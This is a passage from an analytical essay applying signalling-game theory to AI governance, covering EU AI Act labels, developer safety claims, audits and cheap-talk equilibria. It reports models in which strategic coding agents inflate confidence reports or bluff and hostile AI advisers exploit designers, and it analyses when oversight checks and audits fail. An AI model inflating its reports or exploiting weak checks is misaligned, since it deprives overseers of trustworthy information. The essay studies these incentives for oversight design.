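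Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It divides responsibility between *providers*, which develop AI systems, and *deployers*, which use them. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Transparency*, providers must tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, and must add machine-readable marks to AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. They must also tell people when using emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

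The amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, delayed only part of the EU AI Act's transparency obligations. Providers whose systems were on the market before 2 August have until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). The duties to label deepfakes and public-interest text were not delayed, but Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* notes that deepfakes made before 2 August need no label. A voluntary code of practice sets out ways to comply. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reported in August that Anthropic had explained how it would mark text written by its Claude models.

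### A label that is cheap to omit

In Wu and colleagues' model, a creator discloses AI use if the penalty is at least

[(1 − β)v − (1 − kβ)fv] / β,

where β is the chance of detection and k is the share of a labelled post's revenue that remains after the platform exposes concealment (0.8 in the example). For AI content of quality 1 and an audience with f = 0.5, a 60% chance of detection calls for a penalty of 0.23. The model assumes that the detector is right more than half the time, but the same formula gives 1.9 at a 20% chance and about 49 at a 1% chance, or 49 times the revenue of a handmade post. The EU's maximum fines are large enough to deter most concealment if regulators often catch it. They may do little if regulators rarely do.

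Creators have little reason to hide their use of AI when audiences hardly mind it, so labels are likely to be least reliable where they would change viewers' minds most. If f is 0.95, as the newsletter results suggest, no penalty is needed as long as the chance of detection is at least 21%.

Machine-readable marks help because the AI system adds them, so a creator who wants to hide AI use has to remove the mark instead of leaving out a label. The mark raises the chance of detection only if it survives, and Chaimanowong points out that editing a file or taking a screenshot can remove some kinds of marks.

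Readers can't assume that an unlabelled article was written by a human, even if every publisher follows the labelling rules. According to Loyens & Loeff, AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs no visible label if it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. An author who wrote every word could add a note saying so, but the note would be cheap talk, because anyone can write one.

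## Developers' reports of their safety controls

A developer can write "our system has safeguards against misuse" as easily as an author can write "no AI was used". Regulators, customers and rival companies read such statements, but few can look inside the company to check them. In this signalling game, the developer is the sender, its type is whether the safeguard exists and works, and its statement is a reported control.

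Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, uses *beneficence signalling* to mean any way in which developers show that their technology and methods are good for society. They might publish ethics principles, report fairness scores or agree to independent audits. Companies also send signals they didn't choose, for example through what they leave out of a press release. On this view, a promise to behave ethically carries information only if companies that make it behave better than companies that don't.

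Rosenstock compares a gazelle that leaps high into the air when it sees a predator with a poisonous frog that has bright colours. A slow gazelle can't easily copy the leap, but some harmless frogs have bright colours too. A signal that others can fake can still be informative if it is costly to send, as long as honest senders can bear the cost. Rosenstock and O'Connor showed in 2018 that cost and difficulty of faking are interchangeable in a model where players who have cheated can apologise. Cooperation spreads if apologies are costly enough or hard enough to fake, but only if the same players meet often and some of them are willing to accept apologies from the start.

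A signal can also lose its meaning once people reward it. If customers choose systems with high fairness scores, developers will work to raise the score, which may have little to do with fairness in other settings. A developer can also publish its good results and leave out related bad ones without writing anything false. Rosenstock's paper identifies these problems but doesn't predict how large they are, because it offers a framework rather than a solved game.

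### Which strategies spread

Rosenstock draws on evolutionary game theory, which doesn't require anyone to work out the best strategy. In its standard model, the *replicator dynamics*, strategies that earn more become more common. A strategy is *evolutionarily stable* if, once almost everyone uses it, a few users of any other strategy would earn less and die out. If the newcomers earn as much against the common strategy as it earns against itself, it must earn more against them than they earn against each other. Strategies can spread this way among companies because companies copy successful rivals and unsuccessful companies close.

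Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, apply this to a race between two AI developers. A safe developer pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe one pays nothing and moves at speed 1.5, but may suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it earned. With the values they use most, the average payoffs per round are:

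| Developer | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, if there is no disaster | 152.4 | 77 |
| Unsafe, with a 60% risk of disaster | 61.0 | 30.8 |

At a 60% risk, safe development isn't stable, because if all developers were safe, any one of them could earn 61 instead of 51 by becoming unsafe. Unsafe development is stable, since a lone safe developer would earn 0.6 instead of 30.8. Yet every developer would earn more if all were safe than if all were unsafe.

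At a 75% risk, both strategies are stable because a lone developer would earn less by switching. A lone unsafe developer would earn 38.1 among safe ones, and a lone safe developer would earn 0.6 among unsafe ones, who earn 19.3. Safety spreads only if about 59% of developers are already safe. Because the outcome depends on this starting share, Han and colleagues let developers occasionally switch strategy at random and test whether the population moves more easily towards safe or unsafe development. It moves more easily towards unsafe development until the risk reaches about 78%.

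When the risk of disaster is below one third, developers earn more if they are all unsafe. Han and colleagues count this as the better outcome for society, but their measure includes only the developers' payoffs. At a 30% risk, each unsafe developer earns 53.9, which is 2.9 more than if both were safe. If a disaster also harmed outsiders by 10 per developer, the expected harm of 3 would outweigh that gain.

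### Pledges that rivals can enforce

Han and colleagues then let the two developers agree in advance to act safely. The agreement takes effect only if both accept it, and a developer that breaks it can be slowed down as a punishment. A developer that refuses the agreement can take risks without being punished.

The most important strategy is to sign, act safely if the rival also signs, punish a rival that cheats, and act unsafely if the rival refuses. At a 60% risk, two developers that follow this strategy earn 51 each, minus a small deduction for committing. A developer that openly refuses earns 30.8 against them, because neither side acts safely, so the strategy spreads. At a 20% risk, developers that refuse earn 61.6 against each other, so refusal spreads. A regulator that didn't know the risk and punished all unsafe development would discourage it in both cases.

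Some developers may sign an agreement and then cheat. In one version, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, so the punisher stays ahead. If punishing reduces the punisher's speed to 0, the cheat wins the race, and Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive. Punishment by an outside institution has similar results.

The model assumes that developers can tell when a rival has broken its pledge. A regulator or customer usually can't, so the model shows what pledges can achieve once someone can verify them. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) considers journalists who monitor developers and report their findings to users. In *Trust or Check?* (2026), users monitor developers themselves and show trust by monitoring less. If they stop altogether, developers can shift more and more risk onto them.

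### What a false claim has to cost

A simple inequality can illustrate the developer's choice. Suppose a developer without a safeguard gains B by claiming to have one. Producing convincing evidence costs it C, an audit exposes the lie with probability q, and exposure brings a penalty P. The developer makes the false claim if

B > C + qP.

If B is $10 million, C is $2 million and P is $20 million, lying pays when the chance of exposure is below 40%. If the penalty were $3 million, lying would pay even if exposure were certain, because the total cost would be $5 million.

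This assumes that the developer keeps the benefit after it is caught. If customers leave and the benefit disappears, a $3 million penalty deters lying once the chance of exposure is above 8/13, or about 62%. The developer may also be able to actually install the safeguard. If it keeps the benefit either way and the chance of exposure is 80%, lying costs it 2 + 0.8 × 3 = $4.4 million on average. It would then install a safeguard that costs $4 million but lie about one that costs $6 million. A modest fine can therefore deter lying only when the safeguard is cheap enough.

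Penalties can also discourage a developer from reporting faults that it finds itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes *safe harbour* rules, under which companies that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and fix it can receive a lower penalty. If an outside audit has a 30% chance of exposing a fault and the resulting fine would be $3 million, staying silent costs the developer $0.9 million on average. The developer is then better off reporting the fault if the reduced fine is less than $0.9 million.

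### When the auditor decides how often to look

The inequality treats the audit probability as fixed. Suppose instead that the auditor chooses whether to audit each claim, and that catching a false claim is worth ten times what an audit costs. The auditor is then willing to audit only if at least 10% of claims are false. With a penalty of $20 million, a developer without the safeguard is indifferent between lying and not lying when the auditor checks 40% of claims. In equilibrium, the auditor therefore checks that share, and these developers lie just often enough to make 10% of claims false.

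If the penalty doubles to $40 million, the auditor checks only 20% of claims, and 10% are still false. The higher penalty reduces auditing but doesn't make claims more reliable. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI that solves problems and another that audits it. It also cites laboratory experiments in which higher punishments reduced inspection, as the theory predicts, but affected offenders more than it predicts.

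An auditor that commits to a rate of inspection avoids the paradox, because its rate no longer falls when the penalty rises. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) compares audits with and without this commitment, where the auditor checks whether an AI operator has properly removed the influence of data from a model. Only the operator knows how well it has complied. The auditor's best level of inspection depends on whether it announces that level before the operator acts. A law that requires annual audits similarly commits to a frequency, but it can't guarantee that auditors will be thorough.

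### Costs before and after a promise

CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a report from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, looks at how governments and companies can make their intentions on AI credible. It defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to keep its word. Spence's students, by contrast, pay for their education even if they are honest. CSET describes four mechanisms:

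- **Tying hands.** The sender makes a public commitment, such as a promise to test its models, and loses credibility if it breaks it.
- **Sunk costs.** The sender pays at the start, for example by building testing facilities.
- **Installment costs.** The sender keeps paying later, for example through continuing verification of its systems or accounting for the chips in its data centres.
- **Reducible costs.** The sender pays at the start but can recover some of the cost, depending on what it does next. Investment in models that are easier to interpret is one of CSET's examples.

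Like other costly signals, a testing facility distinguishes careful developers from careless ones only if it costs the careless ones more or is worth less to them. Ongoing verification seems more promising, because a developer that has the safeguard it reports loses little by being checked, while one that lacks it risks exposure at every check.

### Current laws and pledges

Several recent measures in the United States use these mechanisms. They differ in who bears the cost and who can check the claim.

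| Measure | What is costly, and to whom | Who can verify the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual audits for large developers, and fines for violations | The auditor and two state bodies, while the public gets a redacted summary |
| California AB 1405, as introduced | Registration and exposure to complaints, for auditors | The state can identify auditors, but doesn't check developers' claims itself |
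| White House accord | Internal controls, an auditor and board reviews, for six companies | An auditor each company hires and a committee of its own board |
| Embedded-evaluator pledges | Access to confidential work, for Anthropic and OpenAI | The evaluators, and others only if the evaluators can share their findings |
| Anthropic's pause policy since February 2026 | Lost time and revenue if it pauses, for Anthropic | Outsiders could see a pause, but not easily whether one was due |

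Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside verification. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes SB 315 as a move beyond self-reported compliance. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the governor signed it on 6 July 2026, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From January 2028, these developers must have an independent audit every year. New York requires only one audit, when a developer first becomes large enough for its law to apply, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

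Illinois will ban material false statements about catastrophic risk starting in January 2027, a year before its audits begin. During that year, the chance that a false statement is exposed will depend on other sources, such as the centre New York has set up at Binghamton University. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that this centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help review the safety frameworks developers submit.

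The maximum fine in Illinois is $3 million per violation, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. This is 0.6% of annual revenue for a company at the threshold, and less for larger ones. Fines for several violations could add up, and bad publicity could cost far more, but the fine for a single violation is probably too small to deter a valuable lie.

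The audits check whether a developer follows its own published framework. They can show that a reported control is in place, but a developer with a modest framework may pass more easily than one that promised more. Developers also have a reason to promise less, since they could break any promise they add. The law limits this by listing the subjects a framework must cover, including cybersecurity and incident response.

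California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report misconduct by them. Such a register concerns whether auditors are competent and honest, rather than whether developers' reports are accurate. If anyone could enrol, enrolment alone would be weak evidence of an auditor's competence or honesty, so the register's value would depend mostly on complaints and their consequences.

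The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 creates no legally binding rules, as Kanchwala notes in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX's AI business have signed it. Since they all made the same promise, the signatures don't distinguish careful companies from careless ones, but the companies' later actions might. At a meeting on 3 December, they agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date.

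Embedded evaluators would work inside a company, so they could see much more than an auditor who reads a finished report. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to admitting them, and the news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same. Such a pledge is burdensome to keep, but the company can also withdraw it. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) reports that OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would embed outside evaluators in leading AI companies. According to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, the congressional proposals for mandatory safeguards have not become law.

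A company can easily undo a commitment that only it controls, as Anthropic did in February 2026. It had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Outsiders must now judge both whether the safeguards are adequate and how far ahead the company is, and Anthropic knows more than they do about each.

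Anthropic's new policy looks a little like the successful strategy in Han and colleagues' model, in which a player acts safely only if its rival commits to safety too. But that strategy requires an agreement that both sides can see. Anthropic's policy depends instead on the company's lead, so a rival can't bring about a pause by promising to pause as well.

Savine's critical commentary, *Anthropic's Last Brake Disconnects*, contrasts the change with Anthropic's refusal at about the same time to build mass surveillance systems or autonomous weapons for the US government. The refusal cost Anthropic federal business, so it was a costly signal about which work the company will accept. It is much weaker evidence about whether the company would slow down in a race.

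### Auditors who depend on the companies they audit

Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* predicts that AI auditors will work like financial accounting firms. The comparison also suggests how audits could fail, since an auditor may withhold findings to avoid losing the company that hired it as a client. If an auditor finds 80% of false claims but reports only 40% of those, the chance of exposure falls from 80% to 32%. In the earlier example with a $20 million penalty, lying then costs the developer $8.4 million on average, so a false claim worth $10 million is profitable again.

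Broadband Breakfast reports that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, has warned about capture of this kind. The Center's chief technologist, Miranda Bogen, says that outside testers can't change companies' behaviour without other tools. An embedded evaluator who finds a serious fault but can't publish it or stop a release has little effect on the developer's costs.

Even an independent auditor needs a standard to apply. According to CBS News, the industry group TechNet objected that the Illinois bill would make private auditors reach "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. If auditors disagree about what counts as compliance, a developer can choose a lenient one. The bill's House sponsor replied that boutique firms and large accounting firms could already do the work, and lawmakers amended the bill to clarify auditors' qualifications. Krywko writes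 in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### Costs that show size

An expensive signal may show that a company is large rather than careful. Suppose a testing facility costs $20 million, and a reputation for safety is worth $50 million to a large careless developer and $10 million to a small careful one. Only the careless developer builds the facility, so a customer who treated it as evidence of safety would choose the careless one.

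Expensive requirements can also become what the Center for Democracy & Technology calls "regulatory moats", which keep newcomers out. Illinois reduces this problem by applying its audit duty only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. But smaller developers that want to prove their safeguards work must then pay for an audit the law doesn't require.

### Safety reports that reveal secrets

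Describing a safeguard in detail may help rivals copy a product or help attackers get around the safeguard. A careless developer can also cite these risks as an excuse for saying little. The unravelling argument, in which silence counts as bad news, is weaker here because careful developers also have good reasons to stay silent.

One solution is to give different information to different receivers. Under SB 315, state bodies get the full audit report and the public gets a redacted summary. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers send commercially sensitive details, such as training methods and plans for new models, only to government. Other developers and independent experts would receive information about risks, incidents and safeguards. Developers would receive this information only if they contributed their own,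 so that they couldn't benefit from others' reports without sharing theirs.

This works less well when the same fact belongs in both categories. Kolt and colleagues give the example of an advanced alignment technique, which may make a system both safer and more capable. The developer would want to keep the technique from rivals, but independent experts might need to see it to judge whether it works.

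## The equilibrium concepts compared

The ten cases use different solution concepts, mostly because they differ in who can commit to a rule in advance. Where a case has several models, the table shows the main one.

| Case | Sender | Receiver | Hidden type | What is costly | Who can commit | Solution concept | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased advice | Language model | User | State of the world | Nothing | Nobody | PBE | Messages reveal only an interval |
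| Unknown alignment | AI adviser | Designer | The AI's goal | Nothing | Designer | Best weighted payoff over the best and worst cases | Rarer attributes limit the harm a hostile AI can do |
| Deference | AI | Person | What the AI has observed | Nothing, or asking | Nobody | Best joint strategy, which is also a PBE | An AI that shares the person's goals may still act without asking |
| Paid confidence reports | Coding agent | User | Honesty and ability | Losing future fees | Nobody | Markov PBE | Strategic agents inflate their reports |
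| Scored reports | AI agent | Overseer | Chance of success | Inaccurate reports | Overseer | Stackelberg equilibrium | A raised bar sorts agents perfectly despite inflated reports |
| Prompts and detectors | Person using a language model | Reader or filter | Intent | Guardrail penalties | Nobody, or the filter | PBE | All senders may choose harmless prompts if deceptive ones cost enough |
| Submitted reasons | Prover | Verifier | Whether the claim is true | Checking | Verifier | Verifier-first equilibrium | Proofs are reliable if the verifier fixes its rule first |
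| Job applications | Applicant | Employer | Ability | Effort | Nobody | PBE with D1 | Cheaper writing can make letters less informative |
| Content labels | Creator | Viewers | Use of AI | Penalty for concealment | Platform | Subgame perfect equilibrium | A disclosure rule pays only in a middle range of AI quality |
| Safety reports | Developer | Auditor | Whether the safeguard works | Exposure of a false claim | Auditor, if the law fixes its schedule | Mixed equilibrium | Larger fines reduce auditing but not the share of false claims |

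### One game with and without commitment

Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Cheap Talk*, give a small game in which commitment changes the result. States A and B are equally likely. The sender sees the state and sends a costless message, and the receiver then picks one of four actions. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's:

| Receiver's action | State A | State B |
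|---|---|---|
| Strong A | −1, 3 | 3, −5 |
| Mild A | 2, 2 | −2, −2 |
| Mild B | −2, −2 | 2, 2 |
| Strong B | 3, −5 | −1, 3 |

The receiver most prefers the strong action that fits the state. The sender prefers the mild action to that one, and gains most from a strong action that doesn't fit. If the receiver believed every message, a sender in state A would get −1 by reporting A and 3 by claiming B, so truthful messages can't be an equilibrium unless someone can commit.

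| Who can commit | Messages | Receiver's response | Sender's average | Receiver's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (babbling) | Carry no information | Either mild action | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody (best equilibrium for the sender) | True 75% of the time | Strong or mild, by coin toss | 0.5 | 1 |
| Sender | True 75% of the time | Mild | 1 | 1 |
| Receiver | Always true | Strong or mild, by coin toss | 0.5 | 2.5 |

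When messages are true 75% of the time, the receiver is indifferent between the strong and the mild action. Without commitment, it has to toss a coin between them, because otherwise the sender would prefer one of its two messages and would not randomise.

A sender that can commit, as in Bayesian persuasion, keeps the same mix of true and false messages and gets the mild action every time. This assumes that an indifferent receiver does what the sender prefers. Kazıklı, Gezici and Yüksel (2026), in *Truth Revelation, Information Hiding, or Misinformation*, defend the assumption by noting that the sender can break the tie by adjusting its rule slightly. Here, if messages are true 74% of the time, the receiver strictly prefers the mild action and the sender still gets 0.96.

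A receiver that can commit randomises between the mild and strong actions with the same probabilities as it would without commitment, but now the messages are always true. The sender loses nothing by telling the truth, because the receiver has promised not to take full advantage of it. Choosing the mild action 51% of the time instead of 50% would make honesty strictly better for the sender. Without the promise, a receiver that trusted the message would always take the strong action, and the sender would go back to lying.

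If the receiver always took the mild action that fits the state, both sides would get 2, which is better for both than any result in the table except the last. *Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2026) shows that such waste is common. For almost all payoffs, if a cheap-talk equilibrium involves randomising over actions, some other outcome would help one side without hurting the other. If the sender's payoff depends only on the receiver's action, as when it always wants acceptance, then under mild assumptions every cheap-talk equilibrium in which messages change that action is wasteful. Persuasion is often wasteful too, although an earlier result by Ichihashi rules this out when the receiver has only two actions.

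The receiver doesn't always gain by committing. In the accept-or-reject example with costless claims, every sender would send the message with the best chance of acceptance, whatever rule the receiver committed to. Sender commitment raises the sender's payoff in this example from 0 to 0.75 and leaves the receiver's at 0. Receiver commitment becomes valuable when a false report itself lowers the sender's payoff, as in Lovén and Tarkoma's scored approval game.

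### Whose rule is fixed

A deployed language model resembles a committed sender because its weights are fixed, but persuasion also requires users to know the sender's rule, which they rarely do. The appropriate concept also depends on which side adapts faster. If users take months to change how they respond, and developers retrain the model on those responses every few weeks, training will push the model toward its best reply to its current users. PBE describes where that process would settle if users eventually adapted too. If users learn a model's habits while its weights stay the same, the model is in effect the leader, although its developer may never have chosen those habits for their effect on users.

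An acceptance policy written into software is closer to receiver commitment. Kazıklı and colleagues mention work on games in which the receiver designs its policy to make the sender reveal as much as possible. The receiver must follow this policy even when breaking it would give a higher payoff. In the small game, the receiver must take the mild action half the time, although it knows the strong one would give it a payoff of 3 instead of 2. A human reviewer who could override the policy would be tempted to do so, and senders would learn to expect it.

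A user who reads an answer and then decides what to do has made no commitment. PBE fits this case best, provided the user has some accurate idea of how the system behaves.

### Removing babbling

Without commitment, a game may have several equilibria, and babbling is always one of them in cheap talk. The intuitive criterion and D1 can't remove it, because a babbling sender can use every message, so that no message is unexpected.

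In 1993, Joseph Farrell proposed a test that relies on the ordinary meaning of words. A *neologism* is a statement that nobody makes in the equilibrium but that the receiver would understand, such as "I am type 1". It is credible if the types it names would gain from being believed and no other type would. An equilibrium is *neologism-proof* if no credible neologism exists.

Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, examines three of Farrell's games. In each, the receiver has one action that suits type 1, one that suits type 2, and one that is best if it can't tell them apart. The cells give the sender's payoff if it is type 1 and then if it is type 2:

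| Receiver's action | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits type 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Suits type 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 1 | −1, 0 |
| Best if the type is unknown | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 2 |

In Game 1, babbling gives both types a payoff of 2. If the receiver believed the statement "I am type 1", type 1 would get 3 and type 2 would get 0, so the statement is credible and babbling fails the test. In Game 2, both types prefer not to reveal their type, so babbling passes and the informative equilibrium fails.

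Game 3 shows the weakness of the test. The game's only equilibrium is babbling, which gives type 1 a payoff of 0 and type 2 a payoff of 2. If the receiver believed the statement "I am type 1", making it would raise type 1's payoff to 2 and lower type 2's to 1. The statement is therefore credible, and the test rejects the only equilibrium. But if type 1 always made the statement, the receiver would infer that any sender who didn't make it was type 2, and that sender would get 0. Type 2 would then prefer to make the statement too and get 1, so the receiver could no longer believe it.

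The test also rejects both equilibria for the shop assistant with a bias of 0.1. In the two-interval equilibrium, the customer spends 0.65 after the higher message. If she believed the assistant's statement that "it is worth more than 0.633", she would spend 0.817. The assistant prefers 0.817 to 0.65 exactly when the value is above 0.633, so the statement is credible. The test rejects the babbling equilibrium because a similar statement is credible there.

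Zeng's own criterion, *persuasiveness*, compares whole equilibria instead of testing one unexpected message at a time. Equilibrium X is more persuasive than Y if it uses some message for which two conditions hold:

- At least one of the types that send the message in X is strictly better off in X than in Y.
- Any other types that send it in X, even if they start out preferring Y, would want to switch once the rest had left Y, because staying behind would reveal too much about them.

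This picks the informative equilibrium in Game 1 and babbling in Game 2, and it keeps the only equilibrium in Game 3. It doesn't always pick the most informative equilibrium in Crawford and Sobel's model. The condition from Chen, Kartik and Sobel picks that equilibrium under certain assumptions, but it needs a lowest type, which many games lack. Zeng leaves open whether any one criterion can select a unique outcome in both Crawford and Sobel's model and Spence's.

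### Results that depend on the selection rule

The choice of criterion matters in costly signalling too. Suppose that only 10% of workers in Spence's market belong to Group I. If nobody acquires education, everyone earns the average wage of 1.9. The intuitive criterion rejects this equilibrium. If a Group I worker acquired, say, 0.15 units of education, they would get at most 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, less than 1.9, but a Group II worker could get 2 − 0.075 = 1.925. The employer must therefore attribute the education to Group II and pay 2, so Group II workers deviate. Only full separation survives, in which Group I workers get 1 and Group II workers get 1.5, so both groups are worse off than when nobody acquires education.

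Joseph Stiglitz objected that this reasoning stops too early. If Group II workers acquired 0.15 units of education, employers would pay only 1 to anyone without it. Group I workers would then acquire it too, the wage would return to 1.9, and Group II workers would have gained nothing from their education. Persuasiveness avoids this problem. In Spence's market, it selects separation if more than half of workers are in Group I, and otherwise the equilibrium in which nobody acquires education.

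Vaccari's result about subscription fees depends heavily on the choice of equilibrium concept. Under D1, able applicants put effort into their letters at every fee in the example, and their payoff never exceeds 0.5. If nobody put effort into letters, every applicant would get 0.8, because 80% of applicants are able. This is also an equilibrium, and Zeng's criterion would favour it. Employers would then learn nothing from letters at any fee, so the finding that pooling occurs only at intermediate fees would no longer hold.

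Arghal and colleagues' finding that strategic agents can't be fully truthful depends on ruling out equilibria that are worse for both sides, as do Garber and colleagues' results on deference. The benchmark of language-model advisers depends less on which equilibrium is chosen, because it compared the models with the most informative one. The models' messages would have looked even more revealing compared with any other equilibrium.

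### Can learning reach these equilibria?

Trained systems learn their strategies rather than solving for an equilibrium, so what they learn may matter more than which equilibria a refinement selects. In *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games*, Sahitaj, Tsikiridis and Bichler (2026) had a sender and a receiver learn by repeatedly adjusting their strategies towards higher payoffs. The games came from seven families, each with two types, two signals and two actions. They ran each of four algorithms 50 times from starting points near a chosen equilibrium and 50 times from random ones. A run succeeded if it ended within 0.01 of an equilibrium.

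Gradient ascent and mirror ascent take small steps based on exact average payoffs. The *optimistic* version of mirror ascent also anticipates the next step. PPO, a method that developers have often used to train language models, learns from samples of play. The table gives success rates from nearby and then from random starting points:

| Equilibria in the game | Gradient ascent | Mirror ascent | Optimistic mirror ascent | PPO |
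|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, separating or pooling (three families) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 98–100%, 100% |
| Several, at least one separating (two families) | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Several, all pooling | 56%, 82% | 52%, 82% | 48%, 84% | 88%, 98% |
| One, semi-separating | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |

When a game had both a separating and a pooling equilibrium, the learners' starting point determined which one they reached. In practice, the starting point could be the behaviour a language model learns before training on feedback, together with users' existing habits of trust.

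Sahitaj and colleagues explain part of this pattern with *strict* equilibria, in which every type has a single best signal and the receiver has a single best response to each signal. They prove that some standard algorithms converge to a strict equilibrium from nearby starting points if that equilibrium uses every signal. In a semi-separating equilibrium, some type is indifferent between signals, so it has no incentive to keep choosing them with the probabilities the equilibrium requires. In the experiments, three of the four algorithms kept changing their strategies until the end and did not settle near the semi-separating equilibrium.

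With four types, signals and actions, optimistic mirror ascent was again the only method to reach the semi-separating equilibrium. It typically needed about 9,900 steps from nearby starting points, compared with about 40 in the smaller game, and it succeeded in 82% of runs from random starting points.

When the check is demanding enough to separate good AI outputs from bad ones, the separating equilibrium is strict. Once the check becomes easy, the only informative equilibrium is semi-separating, so learners might never settle there, or might end up with nobody checking. The same doubt applies to other predictions that depend on exact randomisation, such as the bluffing rate of coding agents, the share of honeypots left idle, and the 10% of safety claims that are false in the audit game. These percentages could still hold on average if play cycles around them. Sahitaj and colleagues measured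 the final strategies, not their average over time.

Babbling isn't a strict equilibrium either, because a sender whom the receiver ignores is indifferent between all messages. This fits Condorelli and Furlan's simulations of cheap talk, in which both the sender and the receiver were reinforcement learners with quadratic payoffs like Crawford and Sobel's. According to Babichenko and colleagues, the learners converged to the one equilibrium that is efficient for both sides. For a bias of 0.1, that would be the two-interval equilibrium. The language models in the benchmark were far more informative, but they had not learned by playing against a receiver that adapted to them.

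Fast learning can't achieve such success in every cheap-talk game. Finding an equilibrium is trivial because babbling is always one, but Babichenko and colleagues prove that finding the sender's best equilibrium is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. Even deciding whether either side can do better than babbling is NP-hard. If the sender can commit, however, a simple linear program finds the best solution.

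These hardness results are worst-case results for games with many states and many actions. The proof shows only that it is hard to get within about 0.00001 of the best payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, so it doesn't rule out a fast method that comes close enough for practical purposes. Babichenko and colleagues also give efficient methods for games with a fixed number of states or with only two actions, such as accept-or-reject decisions.

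### When the receiver is wrong about the game

All these concepts assume that the probabilities and payoffs are *common knowledge*, meaning that both sides know them, know that the other side knows them, and so on. How much a mistake about them matters depends on what makes the message credible.

A wrong estimate of the share of good outputs does no harm when a costly check separates the types, when nobody can forge the evidence, or under Lovén and Tarkoma's approval bar. It can do harm under persuasion, because the sender designs its test to leave the receiver only just willing to accept. Suppose the receiver thinks half of all outputs are good, and the test passes all the good ones and half of the bad ones. If only 40% are actually good, the receiver still accepts everything that passes and loses 0.2 per output. If half are good but the receiver thinks only 40% are, it rejects everything.

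A mistake about costs can be worse. Suppose the receiver believes that the check costs a sender with a bad output 1.2, but software has cut this to 0.3 and the cost for a good output to 0.1. The receiver accepts every checked output, so every sender checks. With half of outputs bad, the receiver loses 0.5 per output, whereas it would have gained 0.5 if its belief about the costs had been true. Employers who kept trusting tailored letters after ChatGPT appeared risked the same mistake.

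A receiver can benefit from slightly misjudging the sender's goal. Suppose the shop's customer thinks the assistant's bias is 0.1 when it is 0.2. She spends 0.15 or 0.65, depending on the message, as she would in the equilibrium for a bias of 0.1. The assistant now sends the higher message whenever the value is above 0.2. Her average loss is 0.046, compared with 0.061 in the most informative equilibrium if she knew the true bias. Her mistake works like a commitment, because it stops her from discounting the higher message as much as she should.

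This fails if the assistant's goal is opposed to hers. An assistant that wanted her spending to be as far as possible from the product's value would reverse the two messages, and her loss would rise to 0.286, more than three times what she would lose by ignoring the assistant. Results that assume a shared payoff also fail when goals are opposed. In the file-deletion game, a person who treats waiting as a sign of modern code gets an average payoff of 1.75 with an AI that shares her goals, but −0.25 with one that wants her to do badly.

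Fudenberg and Liang's designer doesn't need to know the AI's goal, but if an attribute is more common than the designer thinks, a hostile AI can do more harm than the designer allowed for.
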